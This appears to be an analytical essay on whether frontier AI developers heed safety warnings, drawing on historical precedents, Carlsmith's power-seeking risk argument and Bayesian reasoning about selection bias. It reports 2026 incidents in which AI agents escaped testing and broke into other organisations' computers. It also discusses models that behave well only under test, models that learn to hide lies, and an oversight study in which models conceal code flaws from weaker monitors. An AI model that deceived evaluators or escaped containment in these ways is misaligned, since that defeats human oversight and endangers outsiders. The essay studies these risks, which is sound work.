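Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, which could eventually let outsiders check the companies' accounts of their own decisions. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the companies have not given the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. thezvi also doubts Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's assurance that the company would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely, because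 Amodei does not explain how he would find out. Amodei himself has written that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

These promises have been a poor guide to what the companies did. Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause in February, but paused or delayed work several times over the next ten months. The break-ins and the public reaction to them probably had more influence than the wording of any policy.

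### Sorting the decisions

The table leaves out Anthropic's training delay, because no specific warning prompted it, and the limits on its employees' use of one model.

| Outcome | Decision | Source of the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Went ahead | Microsoft's Bing chatbot, 2023 | OpenAI, according to The Wall Street Journal |
| Went ahead, then withdrew | GPT-4o update, 2025 | Some of OpenAI's expert testers |
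| Went ahead with limits | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI's evaluations |
| Delayed nine months | Full version of GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI's researchers |
| Delayed about six months | First version of Claude | Doubts within Anthropic |
| Delayed two weeks, and longer for the largest run | OpenAI's training, summer 2026 | Break-in at Hugging Face |
| Delayed several weeks | Anthropic's riskier training, summer 2026 | Break-ins at three organizations |
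| Delayed | Meta's Muse model, 2026 | Safety and security concerns |
| Delayed 11 days | OpenAI's training, September 2026 | A research model's escape attempt |
| Delayed until filters improve | Anthropic's general releases, autumn 2026 | Anthropic's checks on its filters |
| Withdrew before release | GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI's researchers |

Seven of these 11 decisions were delays, and the 2026 delays of known length lasted days or weeks. No developer in the table permanently gave up a capability because of a warning. They made time for repairs, then continued, or planned to continue, developing more powerful models.

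The table probably makes developers look more cautious than they are. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, which have reasons to publicize restraint. Amodei argues that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit staff and sometimes win customers. If a manager launches a product despite a tester's warning and nothing visibly goes wrong, outsiders will probably never hear about it. The Bing and GPT-4o decisions became known because the public saw the products' faults. The proportions in the table therefore can't be used to predict how often developers will heed a warning.

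Even serious incidents can stay private for months. Google's model broke into the three companies in May 2026, but Google did not disclose this until September 18, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

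## How well the precedents predict AI developers' choices

AI developers' own record cannot yet show how often they heed warnings, so people trying to predict their choices study older industries.

### The argument from precedent

The argument has four steps:

1. Companies and governments have often put dangerous technologies into use despite credible warnings.
2. They did so because of profit, rivalry, uncertainty about the harm, and weak oversight.
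3. Frontier AI developers face the same pressures.
4. At least one of them would therefore probably release a dangerously misaligned AI system (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) despite a warning about it.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, relies on a similar conclusion. He estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070 by multiplying the probabilities of six premises, two of which concern deployment. He gives a 40 percent chance that safe systems will be much harder to build than systems that look attractive to deploy but would seek power in unintended ways. If so, he gives a 65 percent chance that some deployed systems will seek power and cause more than $1 trillion in damage. His overall estimate was about 5 percent, which he raised to more than 10 percent in May 2022.

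The historical cases are mainly evidence about the premise he considered 65 percent likely. Even if they made that premise certain, his original total would rise only from about 5 percent to about 8 percent, but strong evidence of restraint could bring it close to zero.

Carlsmith worries that developers will release a system that is very useful and behaves well in tests. He doesn't expect them to knowingly release one that is already failing. He compares the situation to scientists breeding chimpanzees cleverer than people and keeping them in a laboratory, where the chimpanzees design vaccines and military strategies in return for food. Even people who suspected that the chimpanzees might seize power would find it hard not to use them during a pandemic.

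### How well the steps hold up

Decision-makers have gone ahead despite warnings many times, but a collection of disasters cannot show how likely AI developers are to do the same.

The four pressures can't fully explain these decisions, because the same pressures were sometimes present when people held back. DuPont, for example, wanted to make money both when it cut its research on CFC substitutes and when it gave up CFCs.

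The claim that AI developers face the same pressures is the best supported of the four. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Scripps News reports that its market value reached $2 trillion on the first day and then fell to around $1.3 trillion. Its managers now have shareholders to satisfy. In August OpenAI planned to stop supplying its models to Grok Build, a coding tool owned by the rival AI developer SpaceX, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. In December it agreed to continue and to include its Astra models, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The new agreement has stronger protections, which may have settled the concern, but it also let OpenAI keep a customer.

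Rivalry between AI developers has defeated at least one general appeal for caution. In March 2023 an open letter organized by the physicist Max Tegmark asked developers to pause work on giant AI systems for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no developer paused. The Guardian (2023) reported that Tegmark blamed a "race to the bottom". In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport blames the race for the recklessness behind the Hugging Face break-in, though he does not believe it can produce what the companies hope for.

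Carlsmith points out that drug companies also race to be first, but regulation, liability and the market usually keep their safety standards from collapsing. These protections sometimes fail, as they did with Vioxx and OxyContin, and fewer of them have applied to AI developers.

The conclusion that at least one developer would release a dangerous system does not follow from the other steps, because the same pressures can lead to different decisions, but one careless developer would be enough to make it true. If five developers each had a 10 percent chance of releasing such a system, and decided independently, the chance that at least one would do so would be 41 percent. In practice their decisions are linked, since they use similar methods and learn from each other's accidents, and this would probably lower the figure.

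The argument also assumes that harm starts with a decision to release something. Nobody made such a decision before the break-ins of 2026, when AI agents got out of tests and into other companies' computers. Carlsmith foresaw this and called it "unintentional deployment". Of the older cases, only the Trinity test resembles it, because that test could also have harmed outsiders. A developer could therefore be very careful about what it sells and still cause a disaster.

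### Where AI differs from the older cases

**Many warnings about AI come from the people in charge of developing it.** Lucy Deane, who warned about asbestos, did not run an asbestos company, and the engineers who questioned MCAS did not run Boeing. In 2023, AI industry leaders warned that the technology posed a risk of extinction. The same month, Sam Altman and two other OpenAI executives proposed an international body like the one that monitors nuclear energy, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. More recently, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes, about 1,337 employees, including senior people from all the major Western developers, asked the US government to help them pace AI progress.

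The leaders of AI companies already know about the warnings, which should make restraint more likely. When the scientists who did recombinant DNA research warned about it, most researchers stopped. But a general warning about AI is different from a warning about the model that a company plans to sell next month. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". An executive who believes powerful AI is inevitable can sincerely warn the public and still conclude that his own company should keep building it.

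**A catastrophe would reach the developers too.** This also favors restraint, as it did when the Trinity physicists checked whether the atmosphere could burn. The prospect of dying deters only people who believe the danger is real and think their own decision matters. One release might add very little to the total risk, and a developer that holds back could still die because of a rival's system. Carlsmith adds that people have often risked their lives for power, glory, a cause or a scientific discovery.

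**The harm could come too fast to reverse.** Governments had decades to phase out leaded gasoline, and Merck could stop selling Vioxx. An AI system that copied itself onto an unknown number of computers would be much harder to withdraw. That makes a bad release much more harmful, though no more likely. Developers are trying to react faster. OpenAI has built a "control room" that can stop the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has also barred internet access during training, Reuters reports. But a fast switch helps only if someone notices the problem while the system is still running on the company's machines.

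**Most countries have no regulator that must approve a new model.** Frances Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the American market because Merrell needed the FDA's permission to sell it. Without such a regulator, a dangerous release is more likely, though requiring approval doesn't always prevent one, as the 737 MAX shows. Amodei wants regulators to be able to stop the training or deployment of any model that fails safety requirements, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

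AI Impacts points out that the risks of past technologies mostly grew with the number of units. Two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one, so stopping half of the plants prevents about half the harm. But if one powerful AI system could cause a global disaster, stopping half the dangerous systems might prevent very little harm. The degree of restraint that worked tolerably for nuclear power would then be inadequate.

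**An AI system might behave well only while someone is testing it.** Carlsmith thinks this is true of very few familiar technologies. Volkswagen's diesel cars did run cleanly only during emissions tests, but engineers had programmed them to, whereas an AI system might do this without anyone intending it.

Carlsmith cites an example from much simpler software. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his simulated evolving organisms replicated. After each mutation, his program measured the new organism's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the organism if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test and stop replicating during it. When Ofria randomized the test conditions to make them harder to recognize, the organisms evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time, so some passed by luck.

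Boeing could have learned how crews would react by testing more pilots in a simulator, but an AI developer might run every sensible test and still get a false result. This difference makes AI developers more likely to release a dangerous system without knowing it, and weakens the comparison with companies that ignored evidence.

Early accidents are less reassuring for the same reason. Carlsmith expected "warning shots", in which weaker systems lie or break out of containment, and the break-ins of 2026 look very much like them. He gave several reasons why such warnings might not be enough. Training a model not to lie might teach it only to avoid lies that people can detect. More capable systems would also get caught less often, which could make it look as if developers had solved the problem.

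### The case for expecting restraint

AI Impacts suggests that dramatic accidents help create social norms that hold back a technology, since opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima. It argues that the world would be much safer if people viewed building AI in defiance of regulations the way they now view infecting research subjects without permission. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, has also argued that slowing AI down is more feasible than many people assume, and that winning a race to build AI is worth little if the AI would kill the winner.

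AI Impacts also gives reasons to doubt that the precedents apply to AI. Climate scientists could make solar geoengineering taboo while few people worked on it, but many researchers have already built careers in AI. Inspectors can recognize a nuclear plant early in its construction, whereas a data center that is training a dangerous model may look like one that is updating a search engine. AI companies can also keep more of the value they create than developers of geoengineering or nuclear power could.

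Matthijs Maas wrote in Verfassungsblog that restraint has been more common than people remember, but he is careful about applying this to AI. He identifies several conditions that seem to have helped countries hold back on their own. Development took a long time, the payoff was uncertain, and there was nothing profitable to sell along the way. The public disliked the technology, and a single institution often controlled it. In 2022, he found these conditions weaker or absent in AI. Public dislike of AI has probably grown since then, but developers now have even more to sell.

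The lie detector is a warning about restricting a technology in only some settings. Courts have mostly rejected its results since a 1922 murder trial, and scientific reviews have supported that decision. But nobody had to approve its use outside the courts, and by 1983 American employers and others outside the federal government were using it for more than a million hiring tests a year, according to Issues in Science and Technology. The same could happen with AI if only some of its developers and users have to meet a standard.

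The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, expect organizations to adopt it slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Carlsmith partly agrees. He writes that if developers could not stop household robots from killing cats, we should expect the robots to be unprofitable rather than to kill many cats. This argument is a good reason to doubt that hospitals or airlines will soon hand over control to unreliable AI. It is less reassuring about developers, because the break-ins of 2026 happened during their own testing and did not depend on customers adopting the product.

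### Calls to calculate the odds

Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the probability that a superintelligent system would escape human control. He calls this probability the "Compton constant", after the risk limit Arthur Compton supposedly set for the Trinity test. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said in The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). His own estimate was 90 percent. He believes that if several companies agreed on a number, it would create the political will for international safety rules.

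*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels, Baek, Tegmark and colleagues, shows how such a calculation might begin. The researchers had language models play games in which one model tries to misbehave and another, usually weaker, tries to stop it. In one game, a model hides a flaw in a piece of code and another looks for it. From the results, they calculated that when the stronger model was 400 points ahead on a chess-style rating scale, weaker models could keep it under control 52 percent of the time in a debating game but only 9 to 14 percent of the time in the three other games.

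The strongest argument for putting a number on risk is that other industries already do. Engels and colleagues note that American nuclear reactors must keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. A published estimate also gives critics a specific claim to dispute, which is partly why Carlsmith put numbers on his premises.

The main objection is that nobody yet knows how to calculate the risk from AI. The Trinity physicists understood what would make air burn, so they could overestimate the danger at every step and still show that the bomb was far too weak to ignite it. AI researchers have no comparable theory. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that acting out an escape in a game is very different from actually escaping, and their results vary greatly from game to game. When Carlsmith tried low and high probabilities for his premises, his overall estimate ranged from about 1 percent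 to about 40 percent. A company that wanted to release its model could cite the low end of such a range without lying.

OpenAI has adopted a less numerical method. According to IT之家, it now compiles "safety cases", which require stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended, and it accepts that this slows releases. This method has the same weakness if the company alone decides when the evidence is good enough, but outsiders can at least check the reasoning in the safety case.

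### How far a biased collection should move a forecast

A simple example shows how much depends on the way the cases were chosen. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose decision-makers are either careless and ignore 80 percent of credible warnings, or careful and ignore 20 percent. A reader who has no idea which is true gives each a 50 percent chance, then reads about seven cases in which decision-makers ignored the warning.

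If the seven cases were a random sample, each would be four times as likely with careless deciders (80 percent) as with careful ones (20 percent). Together they would multiply the odds of carelessness by 4^7, or 16,384, so a reader should be practically certain that deciders are careless.

But suppose an ignored warning is 50 times as likely as a heeded one to end up in a history book. Ignored warnings will then make up 99.5 percent of recorded cases if deciders are careless and 92.6 percent if they are careful. Each recorded case of an ignored warning is therefore only 1.07 times as likely if deciders are careless as if they are careful, and seven such cases multiply the odds that deciders are careless by about 1.66.

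She should also allow for the possibility that AI developers are unlike those who made the decisions in the older cases. The last row of the table assigns a 50% chance that they are alike. If they are not, she can't use the older cases to predict AI developers' choices.

| How she reads the seven cases | Chance that AI developers are careless | Chance that they ignore the next warning |
|---|---|---|
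| Before reading them | 50% | 50% |
| As a random sample | Over 99.9% | 80% |
| As a biased collection | 62% | 57% |
| As a biased collection that may not apply to AI | 56% | 54% |

The answer depends heavily on the strength of the bias. If ignored warnings were only five times as likely to be recorded as heeded ones, the seven cases would still raise the chance of carelessness to 98 percent, before any allowance for differences between industries. But a bias of 50 is probably too low for a collection of disasters, because heeding a warning usually prevents the disaster, which keeps the case out of the collection. Collections of restraint, such as those of Maas and AI Impacts, have the opposite bias, so they shouldn't make anyone confident that developers will hold back.

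### What the precedents predict, and the record so far

It is better to derive specific predictions from the old cases and check which come true. The table compares nine such predictions with what AI developers are publicly known to have done by early December 2026.

| Prediction from the older cases | Record so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No developer will permanently give up a profitable ability because of a warning | None is known to have done so | Correct so far |
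| Developers will cite rivals as a reason to continue | Anthropic made its promise to pause depend on having a lead | Correct |
| Developers will act after accidents, not forecasts | OpenAI paused training after a break-in, but limited GPT-6 Astra because of its own evaluations | Mixed |
| Products already in use will be harder to stop | OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in four days, but its August pause did not cover products on sale | Mixed |
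| Companies will be slow to disclose harm | Google took about four months and disclosed only after a newspaper asked | Correct for Google, less so for others |
| Companies will deny that the hazard exists | Anthropic and OpenAI publicize it | Wrong for these two |
| Companies will oppose binding rules | Anthropic's chief executive asks for them | Wrong for Anthropic |
| Managers will keep warnings from reaching the top | Researchers' concerns led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but a suppressed warning would leave no public trace | Unclear |
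| Some developer will release a dangerously misaligned system despite a specific warning | No known case | Untested |

The predictions about rivalry have been largely accurate. KTVU reports that Amodei calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Many of the clearest acts of restraint also came after accidents. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes how OpenAI moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment.

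The precedents have been a poor guide to whether AI companies will deny danger, perhaps because these companies have less to lose by admitting it. Warning that lead was a powerful poison would not have helped the Ethyl Corporation sell more gasoline, but an AI company that warns that its model can find flaws in almost any software also advertises the model's abilities. Companies may not be as candid about faults that only make a product worse, such as dishonesty toward its users.

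The last prediction matters most to the argument from precedent. The closest thing to a test of it came when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. That decision counts against the prediction, but OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale. The test would be harder if a developer had nothing else to sell, a rival was about to overtake it, and the warning rested on a researcher's suspicion about a model that had passed every evaluation.
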